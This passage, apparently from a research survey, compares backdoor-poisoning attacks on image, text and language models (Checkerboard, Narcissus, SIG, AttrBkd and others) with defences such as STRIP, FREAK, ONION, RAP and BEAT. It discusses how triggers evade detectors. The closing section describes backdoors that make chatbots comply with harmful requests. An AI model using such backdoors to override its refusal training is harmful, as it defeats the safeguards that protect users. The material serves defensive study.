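A single poisoned image with the one-pixel checkerboard was enough for a success rate of 74.4%. The image already matched its label, so on a simple reading of the argument, the model should have gained little from learning the pattern. The attack may have worked because the checkerboard is so distinctive that the network learns it before it can recognise the target class well. The ten-class example doesn't account for this possibility because it treats the evidence from the image as fixed.

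How well a trigger works also depends on the network. With the same 20 poisoned images, the checkerboard succeeded 98.8% of the time on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 35.8% of the time on a small vision transformer. A detection rate for one architecture may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another, even if the attacker changes nothing.

Poisoning more of the target class also strengthens ordinary triggers. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the clean-label versions of BadNets and Blend, along with Label-Consistent, all had success rates above 90% once the attacker poisoned 70% of the target class. When most pictures of birds contain a patch, the patch becomes a reliable sign of a bird, and the model learns to rely on it. Accuracy on clean target-class images fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. An owner with labelled clean images could notice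 this difference without seeing a triggered input.

Amplifying the trigger at test time also strengthens it. If the trigger's effect grows in proportion to its amplitude, doubling a trigger of strength 6 in the ten-class example lowers the entropy after blending from 2.29 bits to 0.42. STRIP can then easily reject an input it would otherwise have accepted.

Whether amplification is worth the risk of detection depends on the attack. For Checkerboard on CIFAR-10, raising the amplitude by half increased the success rate from 95.7% to 99.8%. An attacker who expected a firewall would probably give up those four percentage points. On IN-100, the same increase raised the success rate from 83.8% to 98.1%, and from 74.4% to 95.9% for the model with one poisoned image. These larger gains would give her more reason to take the risk. Yang and colleagues report only one IBD-PSC detection rate per dataset,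 so their results do not show how much easier the amplified trigger would be to catch.

### Checkerboard against other defences

Some other defences also perform poorly against Checkerboard. Yang and colleagues tested it against 19 defences, 17 of which examine the training data, change the training process, or inspect or repair the finished model. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Defence | Method | Result |
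|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Looks for training images with unusual internal features | Found none of the poisoned images and flagged 15% of clean ones |
| PoisonSpot | Tracks how each training image influences the model | Found 5% of poisoned images and flagged 73.8% of clean ones |
| ASSET | Trains a model to give poisoned images a high loss | Found 25% of poisoned images and flagged 38.5% of clean ones |
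| ABL | Isolates images the model learns unusually quickly, then unlearns them | Attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time |
| Neural Cleanse | Tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class | Score of 0.96, below the alarm level of 2 |
| MM-BD | Checks whether one class can win by an unusually large margin | No alarm (p = 0.99) |
| ANP | Prunes neurons that react strongly to small parameter changes | Attack still succeeded 95.5% of the time |
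| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes the model on clean images | Attack still succeeded 94.8% of the time |

PoisonSpot failed even though its designers built it specifically for clean-label attacks. Several of the other defences rely on poisoned images having a lower loss than clean ones, forming their own group in the model's features, or depending on a few neurons. But Checkerboard's poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, and their features mostly overlapped with those of the rest of the target class.

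Spectral Signatures may have found no poisoned images on CIFAR-10 partly because only 20 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned, and such a small group is hard to separate. But poisoned images were also hard to distinguish when they were common within their class. On IN-100, the attacker poisoned 520 of the 1,300 target-class images (40%), and Spectral Signatures again found none of them. ASSET found 11% of them and flagged 26% of clean images.

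These results make it less likely that Checkerboard exploits a flaw specific to perturbation tests. An owner who replaced IBD-PSC with Neural Cleanse or MM-BD would still have missed the backdoor, and a company with access to the training data would have had trouble finding the poisoned images. Yang and colleagues ran none of the 19 defences on a dirty-label version of the same attack, so it is unclear how much of this resistance comes from the correct labels.

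## What frequency screening catches and misses among clean-label triggers

The frequency detector that Zeng and colleagues published in 2021 computes its score from the image alone, without running the model. The argument that correct labels weaken a trigger is about how the model responds to the trigger, so it cannot explain why such a detector would miss a clean-label attack.

### Why labels cannot change an image-only score

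Suppose two attackers plant the same yellow sticker in two copies of the traffic-sign classifier. One uses mislabelled stop signs and the other uses correctly labelled speed-limit signs. Both later submit stop signs with the sticker. If T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, s is the detector's score and τ is the threshold, then

detection rate = P[s(T(x)) ≥ τ],

where x is a random image from outside the target class. The score is a fixed function of the pixels, and the owner sets τ from clean images. Nothing in the formula depends on the training labels, so the detection rate is the same for both attacks.

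The proof assumes that both attackers use the same amplitude at test time and that the detection rate counts every triggered input. If researchers count only the inputs that fool the model, the rates can differ, because the labels affect which inputs fool it. For example, a weak trigger might work only on blurry stop signs, and a blurry background could make the trigger easier to find.

Clean-label attacks can therefore be harder for an image-only detector to catch only if the attackers choose different triggers. The proof does not apply to FREAK, which uses the model's gradients.

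### The Narcissus test

The Narcissus paper has the most direct measurements. Zeng and colleagues ran the 2021 detector on their original clean-label trigger, which has a lot of high-frequency content, and on a smoother version restricted to low frequencies. They also tested Smooth, the low-frequency trigger from the 2021 paper. The false rejection rates in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

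| Trigger | Detection rate | Accuracy | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Narcissus | 100% | 98.34% | 3.3% |
| Smoother Narcissus | 58.96% | 77.83% | 3.3% |
| Smooth | 53.62% | 75.16% | 3.3% |

The calculation is the same as for the 2021 tests and assumes that half the test images are clean. For the original trigger, it gives 1 + 1 − 1.9668 = 0.033. The figures support this assumption. Between the original and the smoother Narcissus trigger, the detection rate fell by 41.04 percentage points and accuracy fell by 20.51, almost exactly half as much, as an even split would produce if the clean images stayed the same.

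The detector caught every input with one of the two Narcissus triggers but only 59% of inputs with the other, because the second trigger is smooth. Both triggers are clean-label, so the difference doesn't come from labeling. The detector still caught inputs with the smooth trigger far more often than it rejected clean images.

Smooth also shows why a detection rate alone can mislead. With 400 poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 90.13% of the time when those examples had wrong labels and 12.71% when they had correct ones. A detector that examines only the image catches 53.62% of triggered inputs in both cases. If the detection and success tests used the same triggered images, at least 36.5% of inputs in the dirty-label attack got past the detector and fooled the model (90.13 − 53.62), compared with at most 12.71% in the clean-label attack.

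The smoother version of the Narcissus trigger succeeded 90.30% of the time with 400 poisoned images, while the original succeeded about 97% of the time with only 25. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 93.16%, compared with 95.59% for a model without a backdoor.

### What clean-label attackers want from a trigger

Clean-label attackers might still prefer triggers that leave smaller traces in the frequency spectrum. They usually limit a trigger's amplitude so that people inspecting the training data are less likely to notice it, and halving the amplitude also halves everything the trigger adds to the spectrum.

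However, a change that people cannot see may be obvious in the spectrum. On CIFAR-10, the 2021 detector caught 99.99% of images with a nearly invisible noise-like trigger but only 90.5% of those with a visible white square. The detector checks for faint, fast variation, which people have difficulty noticing.

Many clean-label triggers also cover the whole image, although the Label-Consistent attack uses small patches at test time. Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) therefore overstate the need for whole-image triggers when they argue from earlier attacks, in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, that clean-label backdoors require them. But an attacker has some reason to spread the trigger out, because a model may ignore a small patch when the rest of the image is already enough to predict the label.

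Spreading a trigger out does not necessarily make its trace smaller. Apart from a scaling factor, the squares of a pattern's coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of its pixel changes. The root-mean-square pixel change is therefore a measure of the whole trace. Qiao and colleagues report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which converts to this measure by the formula

root-mean-square change = 255 / 10^(ratio / 20).

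On CIFAR-10, the result is about 3.7 brightness levels for the BadNets patch, 14 for SIG's wavy stripes and 31 for Refool's reflections. SIG and Refool, the two clean-label triggers, change the image far more in total than the patch does. Whether a frequency detector detects them depends on which frequencies they change and how much those frequencies vary between clean images.

Yue and colleagues measured how the choice of frequency affects a clean-label attack. They compared three triggers on CIFAR-10, where frequency coefficients run from 0 to 31 in each direction. They then tried to remove each trigger with a Gaussian filter, which blurs the image. The pixel changes in the table are calculated from their image-quality figures.

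| Position of the trigger | Pixel change | Success rate | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the highest coefficient | 7 levels | 97.15% | 4.32% |
| Around coefficient 10 | 16 levels | 91.00% | 86.12% |
| Lower still | 21 levels | 88.18% | 84.68% |

The lowest-frequency trigger changed the pixels three times as much as the highest-frequency one but worked less well. Yue and colleagues conclude that networks learn high-frequency triggers more easily. This matters particularly in clean-label attacks, which have no wrong labels to force the model to rely on the trigger. Smooth's low success rate with correct labels fits this explanation, as does the effectiveness of Yang and colleagues' high-frequency checkerboard.

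A clean-label attacker therefore has reasons to use a high-frequency trigger as well as reasons to hide. If the attacker does not expect frequency screening, the chosen trigger may well be unusually easy to catch this way. An attacker can use a smoother trigger to prepare for screening, but will probably have to poison more images or accept a lower success rate.

Dirty-label attackers can also use smooth triggers, and wrong labels make these triggers easier to plant. Qiao and colleagues use relabelled images to plant a low-frequency trigger that changes pixels by only about 1.6 levels on CIFAR-10 and succeeds 99.88% of the time. The average spectrum of 10,000 triggered images closely resembles that of clean ones. *LADDER* (2024) presents another low-frequency attack, which Yang and colleagues list as dirty-label, and reports a similar result for an average over 1,000 images.

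### SIG's stripes and Refool's reflections

SIG's trigger is a regular wave, so its place in the spectrum is easy to calculate. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the wave had an amplitude of 20 and completed six cycles across the 32-pixel image. The cosine for coefficient k completes k/2 cycles, so six cycles correspond to coefficient 12 out of 31. The wave does not line up perfectly with that cosine, so some of its energy (the total of the squared coefficients) falls in coefficients on either side. Coefficients 11, 12 and 13 together contain about 87% of the energy. The stripes vary in only one direction, so they appear on a heat map of the spectrum as a short streak on one edge, a little over a third of the way along.

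SIG's wave is at coefficient 12, well below the highest frequencies. If the frequency content of photographs falls as 1/f², it is about 6.7 times greater at coefficient 12 than at coefficient 31. Natural variation therefore masks SIG's wave more than it masks a checkerboard of the same amplitude, but the wave's energy is concentrated in a few coefficients and its amplitude is fairly high.

A detector that relies on wide bands of fast variation might miss such a narrow streak. The 2021 detector was not trained or tested on regular stripes, so its detection rate for SIG is hard to predict from its results on patches and noise.

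FREAK detected 84.51% of images with SIG's trigger on ImageNet and rejected 4.74% of clean ones. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that it did well because the wave has a high frequency. That depends on how many cycles they used, since the usual six would put the wave at coefficient 12 out of 223 in their 224-pixel-wide images, which is a very low frequency. A better explanation may be that the wave's energy is concentrated in a few frequencies, so a model that relies on the wave should be unusually sensitive to them. The result is also weak evidence about clean-label attacks, because it is unclear whether this test used correct labels.

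Refool's trigger is a reflection, a faint copy of another photograph, so it adds a faint copy of that photograph's spectrum rather than a signal at fixed frequencies. Most photographs have similar spectra, so a reflection changes the overall shape of the image's spectrum less than noise or a pasted square would. A blurred reflection adds even less at high frequencies.

The 2021 detector caught 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images blended with a Hello Kitty picture, but Refool's reflections should generally be harder to detect because they lack a cartoon's hard outlines. One of the alterations used to train the detector also blends in a second photograph, which may help it.

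Qiao and colleagues show visible frequency differences for both SIG and Refool, but their images do not provide a detection rate. One set of images compares each triggered picture with its clean original, which a firewall does not have. Another compares average spectra for some attacks, including SIG. Averaging 10,000 images removes most of the variation between photographs, so a difference clear in the average may be too small to notice in a single input.

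### Why FREAK often misses Checkerboard

When Yang and colleagues tested FREAK on the checkerboard trigger, the detector missed at least half the triggered images on both datasets. Checkerboard should be an easy target for frequency screening, because about 66% of the pattern's energy on a 32×32 image is in the single highest coefficient.

| Dataset | Triggered images rejected | Clean images rejected |
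|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.05% | 13.86% |
| IN-100 | 30.08% | 6.79% |

FREAK did better than chance, unlike IBD-PSC in the same paper, but its error rates would make it a poor firewall. On CIFAR-10, its settings may be partly responsible. By default, Hammoud and colleagues mark the 5,000 frequencies that matter most to the prediction, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 coefficients across its three colour channels. Yang and colleagues must have used a smaller number, and FREAK's performance may depend on which one. This problem does not arise on IN-100, where the images are much larger, yet the detection rate there was even lower.

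Low amplitude cannot be the whole reason FREAK often misses Checkerboard, though Yang and colleagues suggest that it prevents the trigger from producing the strong frequency anomaly FREAK looks for. Hammoud and colleagues' image-quality figures imply that two dirty-label triggers, FTrojan and CYO, changed pixels by only about 1.5 and 0.9 levels on average, and FREAK caught at least 99% of both. Checkerboard changes almost every pixel by 16 levels on IN-100, more than ten times as much, yet FREAK caught only 30% of it.

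More likely, FREAK responds to the model's use of a frequency, and the amount of that frequency in the image matters only indirectly. If the checkerboard only just outweighs the other evidence, the model still relies on the image's shapes and colours, and the pattern of important frequencies may look fairly normal. The IBD-PSC results also suggest that Checkerboard does not dominate the model's predictions the way many dirty-label triggers do.

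Alternatively, the model's response to the checkerboard may have levelled off. The pattern could then be essential to the prediction even though slightly changing its strength would make little difference, and FREAK measures only the effect of slight changes.

Both explanations concern the model, so training labels could affect FREAK's detection rate. Testing this would require running FREAK on a second model trained with the same checkerboard but wrong labels. Without that test, the gap between Checkerboard and FTrojan can't safely be attributed to labels alone, because the networks, datasets and amounts of poisoning also differ.

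Yang and colleagues tested 19 defences, none of them an image-only frequency detector, but another of their experiments suggests that one could work very well. They estimated how much of the checkerboard pattern each image contained by alternately adding and subtracting pixel values and dividing by the number of pixels. They used the estimate to clean the images, but a firewall could use it as a detection score.

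The default trigger moves this estimate by 10 levels on CIFAR-10, apart from a small loss where pixels are already close to black or white. In a clean photograph, neighbouring pixels are similar and mostly cancel out. Even if all 1,024 pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 64 levels, the estimate would have a standard deviation of only

64 / √1,024 = 2 levels.

The trigger would therefore move it by five standard deviations. Fast variation is weaker in real photographs than in independent pixels, so the actual separation should usually be larger. On 224×224 images, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.29 levels, and the trigger's amplitude is 16.

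This score benefits from advance knowledge of the pattern, which a firewall's owner normally lacks. The 2021 detector doesn't need that knowledge, and it caught nearly every image with faint noise-like triggers. It would probably catch the default checkerboard too, though its false rejection rate might be high on unfamiliar images.

### Blurring the trigger away

An owner can also try to remove high-frequency triggers without detecting them. Yang and colleagues applied several filters to the default checkerboard and to a coarser one with squares two pixels wide. For the coarser pattern, they raised the number of poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 from 20 to 100 and kept the amplitude in training at 10. The table gives the success rates after filtering, along with the default model's accuracy on clean images.

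| Filter | Clean accuracy | Default pattern | Coarser pattern | Coarser pattern at twice the amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak blur | 94.3% | 96.0% | 43.5% | 90.9% |
| Strong blur | 93.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Averaging over 5×5 pixels | 88.4% | 1.2% | 15.3% | 72.6% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 91.5% | 0.8% | 23.9% | 94.6% |
| Removing the 16 highest coefficients | 94.7% | 1.2% | 51.5% | 97.8% |

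Strong blurring almost completely disabled the default attack on CIFAR-10. On IN-100, it cut the success rate from 83.8% to 12.5%, but raising the test-time amplitude by 50% brought the rate back up to 42.3%. Recompressing images at quality 75, as a website might do to any upload, would also stop the default attack on both datasets.

Removing the high-frequency coefficients that hold most of the checkerboard's energy weakened the attack. The four highest-frequency coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 66% of that energy, and removing them cut the success rate to 47.6%. Removing the 16 highest, which contain about 81%, nearly eliminated the attack with no loss of clean accuracy.

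The coarser pattern survives better because more of it lies at frequencies the filters preserve. It is also harder for the model to learn, as its much lower success rate with 20 poisoned examples showed. Yang and colleagues changed both the pattern and the number of poisoned examples, so their results do not show how much each contributed to the recovery. On IN-100, the coarser pattern with 650 poisoned images instead of 520 succeeded 55.6% of the time after strong blurring.

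Dirty-label attacks respond to blurring in much the same way. In Qiao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a Gaussian filter reduced FTrojan's success rate from 99.8% to 6.5%, while their own low-frequency trigger still succeeded 98.5% of the time. Among Yue and colleagues' clean-label triggers, the high-frequency one failed after filtering and the lower-frequency ones survived. Across these attacks, a trigger's frequency predicts whether it survives filtering much better than whether the attack is clean-label or dirty-label.

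Results differ on how much blurring reduces accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy was still 93.1% after Yang and colleagues' strong blur, but a Gaussian filter reduced it to 57.3% in Yue and colleagues' experiment and to between 66% and 72% in Qiao and colleagues' tests with a 3×3 filter. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues' models were also trained on blurred images. This would also explain the surprising result that the coarser trigger worked better after strong blurring than after weak blurring. If so, blurring the inputs to an already trained model should reduce accuracy more.

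Another result from Yang and colleagues is hard to explain. When they subtracted the estimated checkerboard from each CIFAR-10 image, the attack still succeeded 50.0% of the time, or 89.2% with twice the amplitude. They conclude that subtraction does not remove the model's reliance on the pattern. But the estimate includes the whole trigger, so subtracting it should leave no trigger at any amplitude, except where pixel values have reached their limits. It would be surprising if those pixels had such a large effect.

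A firewall like Lite-BD could also use one of these filters, rejecting an image if removing the 16 highest coefficients changes its predicted label. With the default checkerboard, the attack succeeds on 95.7% of inputs without the filter and 1.2% with it. If both rates come from the same model, at least 94.5% of these inputs would change label, while clean images probably seldom would. The coarser pattern at twice the amplitude would defeat this firewall, because the model still assigns 97.8% of those images to the target class after filtering.

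## Screening text, audio and language-model prompts

Stability tests are easy to adapt from images to text and sound, because a defender can disturb any kind of input and see whether the prediction changes. Frequency screening has no direct equivalent for text, since text has no brightness values to analyze. But a defender can still look for unnatural text by using a language model to measure how improbable each word is in its context.

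### Replacing words and mixing sounds

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA. Sounds mix much as images do, so the detector adds a random clean recording to each copy of the input. Two sentences cannot be added together, so for text the detector alters each copy by replacing words:

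1. Draw a clean text at random.
2. Rank its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words common in this text but rare in others.
3. Replace 70% of the words in the copy, chosen at random, with the highest-ranking words from the clean text.

As in STRIP, the detector then averages the entropy of the predictions and rejects the input if the average is low. A clean film review should lose its original meaning when most of its words are replaced, but a trigger that survives the replacement should keep the prediction fixed.

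In a task with only two classes, a random clean text often comes from the class the model has already predicted, so its words don't change the prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore drew the text from the opposite class, which cut the false acceptance rate on film reviews from 10.3% to 2.05% at a false rejection rate of 3%.

Tests of the method used film reviews (positive or negative), consumer complaints in ten categories and one-second recordings of spoken digits. The triggers were seven words scattered through a review, ten words scattered through a complaint, and random noise added to a recording. Each attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. The table shows false acceptance rates with 100 altered copies per input.

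| Data | Network | At 3% false rejections | At 1% false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Recurrent | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Complaints | Recurrent | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Complaints | Convolutional | 0.15% | 6.1% |
| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on the sound wave | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on a spectrogram | 5.45% | 7.8% |

The abstract gives lower averages at the 3% setting, 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio. The text figure matches the average for two of the three models, but the average for all three is 1.9%. The audio figure is for one model and excludes triggered recordings that failed to fool it. In the same paper, four image models had no false acceptances at a false rejection rate of 1%, so STRIP was somewhat less accurate on text and audio than on images.

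The long triggers also helped the detector. If it replaces 70 words of a 100-word review, at least one word of a seven-word trigger remains in more than nine out of ten copies, compared with three out of ten for a one-word trigger.

### ONION: deleting improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for trigger words without consulting the protected classifier. They use GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, to calculate a sentence's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. The suspicion score of word i is

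fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

A meaningless "mb" in the middle of one film review scored 86.88, while the word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean review that praised a film's "soccer action". Any threshold that deleted "mb" would therefore also delete "soccer".

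ONION is the closest text equivalent of the frequency detector that Zeng and colleagues trained on imitation triggers. The attacker's training labels cannot affect either detector's scores.

On average, ONION reduced attack success rates by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. It worked much better against stray trigger words than against fluent trigger sentences. For BERT, a widely used text network, it cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger on film reviews from 100% to 40%, but an inserted sentence still succeeded 76% of the time.

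Qi and colleagues designed ONION to repair inputs, but a model's owner could also use it as a detector by rejecting any text from which it deletes a word. In their rare-word test, ONION deleted at least one word from 709 of 912 triggered reviews and from 524 of 1,821 clean ones. This gives a detection rate of 78% and a false rejection rate of 29%, although they had tuned the threshold to preserve accuracy rather than limit false alarms.

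### RAP: adding a word and watching the confidence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, return to testing the classifier's stability, but with a single disturbance prepared in advance:

1. Choose a class to protect, such as "positive".
2. Choose a rare word and adjust its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Continue until adding the word to clean positive texts lowers the probability of "positive" by a set amount, such as 0.1.
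3. Measure this drop for each clean positive text, and set the threshold so that only a tolerated share of the drops, such as 1%, are smaller.
4. When the model classifies a new input as positive, add the word at the start and run the model again. Reject the input if the probability drops by less than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a drop of 0.1 in the predicted probability that a review is positive. When RAP adds its word to a genuine positive review, that probability might fall from 0.98 to 0.80, and the firewall would accept the review. For a negative review with a trigger, the probability might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, and the firewall would reject it. RAP needs just one extra prediction per input, but the owner must be able to edit the model's embeddings.

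Yang and colleagues tested RAP on BERT with three datasets of film and product reviews and two of offensive comments. All the attacks were dirty-label and succeeded more than 95% of the time. The table shows the range of false acceptance rates across the five datasets, with each detector's threshold set for a 1% false rejection rate.

| Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 3.9–72.8% | 3.5–52.2% | 0–0.2% |
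| One inserted sentence | 1.4–82.8% | 93.6–100% | 0–1.4% |
| One rare word, planted by changing only its embedding | 1.1–87.9% | 3.6–55.9% | 0.02–9.7% |

STRIP did much worse here than in its designers' tests. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the short triggers, which STRIP often replaces along with the rest of the text. ONION had trouble with offensive comments because insults, like triggers, can be rare words. Deleting them can make an offensive comment look harmless, which is what the attacker wants.

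The reasoning behind RAP assumes that the poisoned training texts have wrong labels. Yang and colleagues compare planting a backdoor to adversarial training, in which a model learns to keep its prediction when its input is disturbed. In their account, the disturbance is an entire text from another class. The model learns to predict "positive" when the trigger appears in a negative review, so one extra word has little effect on that prediction. A clean-label attack puts the trigger only in texts that already belong to the target class, so this reasoning doesn't show that RAP will catch it.

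### Clean-label attacks on text

A clean-label attacker puts the trigger in positive reviews labelled "positive", then adds it to negative reviews once the model is in use. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a writing style. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) includes clean-label attacks that use grammatical structure and writing style, along with BITE, which works natural-looking words into the text until they become associated with the target label.

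In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite reviews in a chosen style. They asked for mildly positive reviews in the style of the Bible for training, and negative ones in the same style for the attack. A review that called a film a routine, harmless diversion became "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance." They also trained a clean classifier and chose the poisoned texts it was least likely to assign to the target class. Nguyen and colleagues chose images to poison on the same principle.

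When the trigger is a writing style, ONION has no single word to delete. The style can even make the text more probable under a language model. On film reviews, inserting a rare word raised average perplexity by 488, while rewriting in biblical style lowered it by 224. Part of that drop occurs because the reviews are oddly formatted fragments, but perplexity also fell by 16 on news articles.

You et al. poisoned 1% of the training data and measured the attack success rate with each detector in place. The classifier was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

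| Trigger, with correct labels | Dataset | No defence | ONION | RAP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Film reviews | 9.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Rare word | News | 77.2% | 79.8% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| Inserted sentence | Film reviews | 86.1% | 76.5% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Inserted sentence | News | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 96.7% | 97.6% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
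| Biblical style | News | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Young people's slang | Film reviews | 96.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 75.9% |

These are attack success rates, not detection rates. A firewall cannot make an attack succeed more often, so the small increases must come from differences between runs or in how rejected inputs are counted. If a rejected input counts as a failed attack, the three detectors stopped little besides some reviews in slang and a few with an inserted sentence.

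When the trigger was an inserted sentence and the poisoned examples had wrong labels, RAP accepted at most 1.4% of texts containing the trigger. When the labels were correct, it left the attack's success rate almost unchanged. The argument about trigger strength predicts this difference, but these results are only the closest thing to a direct comparison, because the two papers used different classifiers, datasets and amounts of poisoning.

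Qi and colleagues found that ONION cut the success rate of rare-word triggers on news articles by 48 percentage points, while You and colleagues found no reduction. Training labels cannot affect which words ONION deletes, so the difference probably comes from the experimental settings. For example, Qi and colleagues inserted five trigger words in each article, and the thresholds may also have differed. Similar differences in settings could explain some of the failures of STRIP and RAP.

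The type of trigger may matter as much as the labels. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) tested STRIP and RAP on HiddenKiller, an attack that uses a sentence structure as its trigger, and neither detected more than half of the triggered texts. You et al. note that most attacks based on paraphrasing need wrong labels to succeed. If this test of HiddenKiller used wrong labels, they did not make the attack easy to detect.

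### Whether the labels are really correct

Rewriting a text can change its meaning, so an attack described as clean-label may leave some texts with the wrong label. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) reports a test in which seven people judged the sentiment of about 20 film reviews from each of several attacks. The majority verdict matched the label for 93% of ordinary reviews, 69% of those with an inserted sentence and only 18% of those with a syntactic trigger, so the syntactic attack was mostly dirty-label in practice. Although the samples are small, the gap is too large to be chance.

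Choosing the texts that a clean classifier scores as least positive may make this worse, because it favours texts that really are negative. Some of the attacks in the table may succeed partly because of wrong labels.

AttrBkd, You and Lowd's own attack, avoids most of this problem. Its trigger is one feature of a style, such as old-fashioned wording. In every version the readers judged, they agreed with the labels of at least 93% of its reviews. With 5% of the film reviews poisoned, the old-fashioned version succeeded 99.7% of the time with no detector, 99.6% with ONION, 97.0% with RAP and 99.5% with STRIP. This is the clearest evidence that these three detectors can miss a text attack with correct labels, though You and Lowd did not test the same trigger with wrong labels.

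Other defences did better. BadActs, which also runs while the model is in use, cut the success rate of an attack triggered by old-fashioned wording from 99.4% to 9.1% on news articles, but lowered accuracy on clean text by three percentage points. It was much less effective on film reviews, where the attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time, and had almost no effect on blog posts.

The version of AttrBkd that uses an urgent tone as its trigger seemed easy to stop. It succeeded on 84.3% of news articles without a defence, but on 27.3% with ONION, 30.2% with RAP, 17.6% with STRIP and 26.9% with BKI, which filters the training data. Such different methods rarely give such similar results, so the backdoor may have been weaker in the models used for those tests.

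### Prompts to generative language models

STRIP's entropy is hard to interpret for a chatbot, which can reply with any text instead of choosing between two labels as a sentiment classifier does. Even when a model is certain to refuse a request, the entropy of its first word can be high because it might begin with "Sorry", "I" or "Unfortunately". Many online services also return only text, without the probabilities needed to compute entropy.

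The attacker's goal can also be open-ended. Many companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a backdoor can make a chatbot comply when the prompt contains the trigger. The reply then depends on the request, so a detector can't look for one fixed output.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, avoid this problem by looking at refusals, which are much the same whatever the request. Their detector, BEAT, attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, called the probe:

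1. Collect ten harmful requests, sample several replies to each, and choose the request whose replies are most alike. This is usually one the model refuses reliably.
2. Sample ten replies to the probe alone, keep the first ten words of each, and store them.
3. When a prompt arrives, add it after the probe and sample ten more replies.
4. Convert all the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure the earth mover's distance between the two sets. This is the average distance between replies when each is paired with one from the other set in the cheapest possible way.
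5. Reject the prompt if the distance is above a threshold.

Suppose BEAT sampled only four replies at a time and the model refused the probe in all four. If the model still refuses all four times when BEAT adds a clean prompt, the distance is close to zero. If a triggered prompt makes the model comply three times out of four, and a refusal and a compliant reply are 0.8 apart, the distance is 3 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.6.

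BEAT and STRIP both rely on the trigger being strong enough to override other content in the input, although BEAT flags a changed reply and STRIP flags an unchanged prediction. BEAT uses a whole prompt much as SentiNet uses part of an image, so the trigger must override a request that the attacker did not write.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, using a word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger. They also tested it on five versions of Llama-2-7B that attackers had backdoored by corrupting the human feedback used in training. At a false rejection rate of 5%, BEAT detected every triggered prompt in every test. ONION and two detectors that delete or paraphrase parts of the prompt detected between 20% and 76% on average. Each test had only 100 triggered prompts, so BEAT's true detection rate in any one test could be as low as 97%, at 95% confidence.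 A 5% false rejection rate is also high for a chatbot, because it means rejecting one ordinary prompt in twenty.

Sentence-structure triggers were also harder for BEAT to detect, perhaps because adding a prompt to the probe changes the structure of the combined text. The AUROC fell to 0.937, or 0.965 with three probes. Reducing the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10, out of 150 in the original training set, made the attack less successful but left the AUROC above 0.99.

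*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) later reported far less favourable results from running BEAT on five models with backdoors from an attack called BackdoorUnalign. BEAT found a signal in only one, a three-billion-parameter Llama model, where it detected just 2% of triggered prompts at a false rejection rate of 5%. On the other four, it did no better than chance. The paper attributes the failure to the models being small and lacking safety training. If a model doesn't reliably refuse the probe, a trigger has little refusal to remove, so an owner should check that the model does refuse it before relying on BEAT.

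ConfGuard, another recent detector, flags replies that the model produces with unusually high confidence, which makes it the closest equivalent of STRIP for generated text. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises it as impractical when one trigger can produce several different replies. *STAR* (2026) detects backdoors planted in the prompt, where the attacker exploits the model's reasoning and its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. These attacks involve no poisoned training data, so they are neither clean-label nor dirty-label.

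A clean-label attack on a generative model would use training examples whose replies are all acceptable. The fine-tuning attacks that Yi and colleagues tested instead pair triggered harmful requests with harmful replies, which a reviewer could notice. Their main experiments include no clean-label attack, so BEAT's perfect detection rates do not show whether it would detect one.

To keep the replies acceptable, an attacker could put the trigger only in harmless requests with helpful answers and hope the model learns to associate it with compliance. By the argument about trigger strength, such a trigger might be too weak to make the model answer BEAT's probe, but it might also be too weak to make the model obey the attacker.
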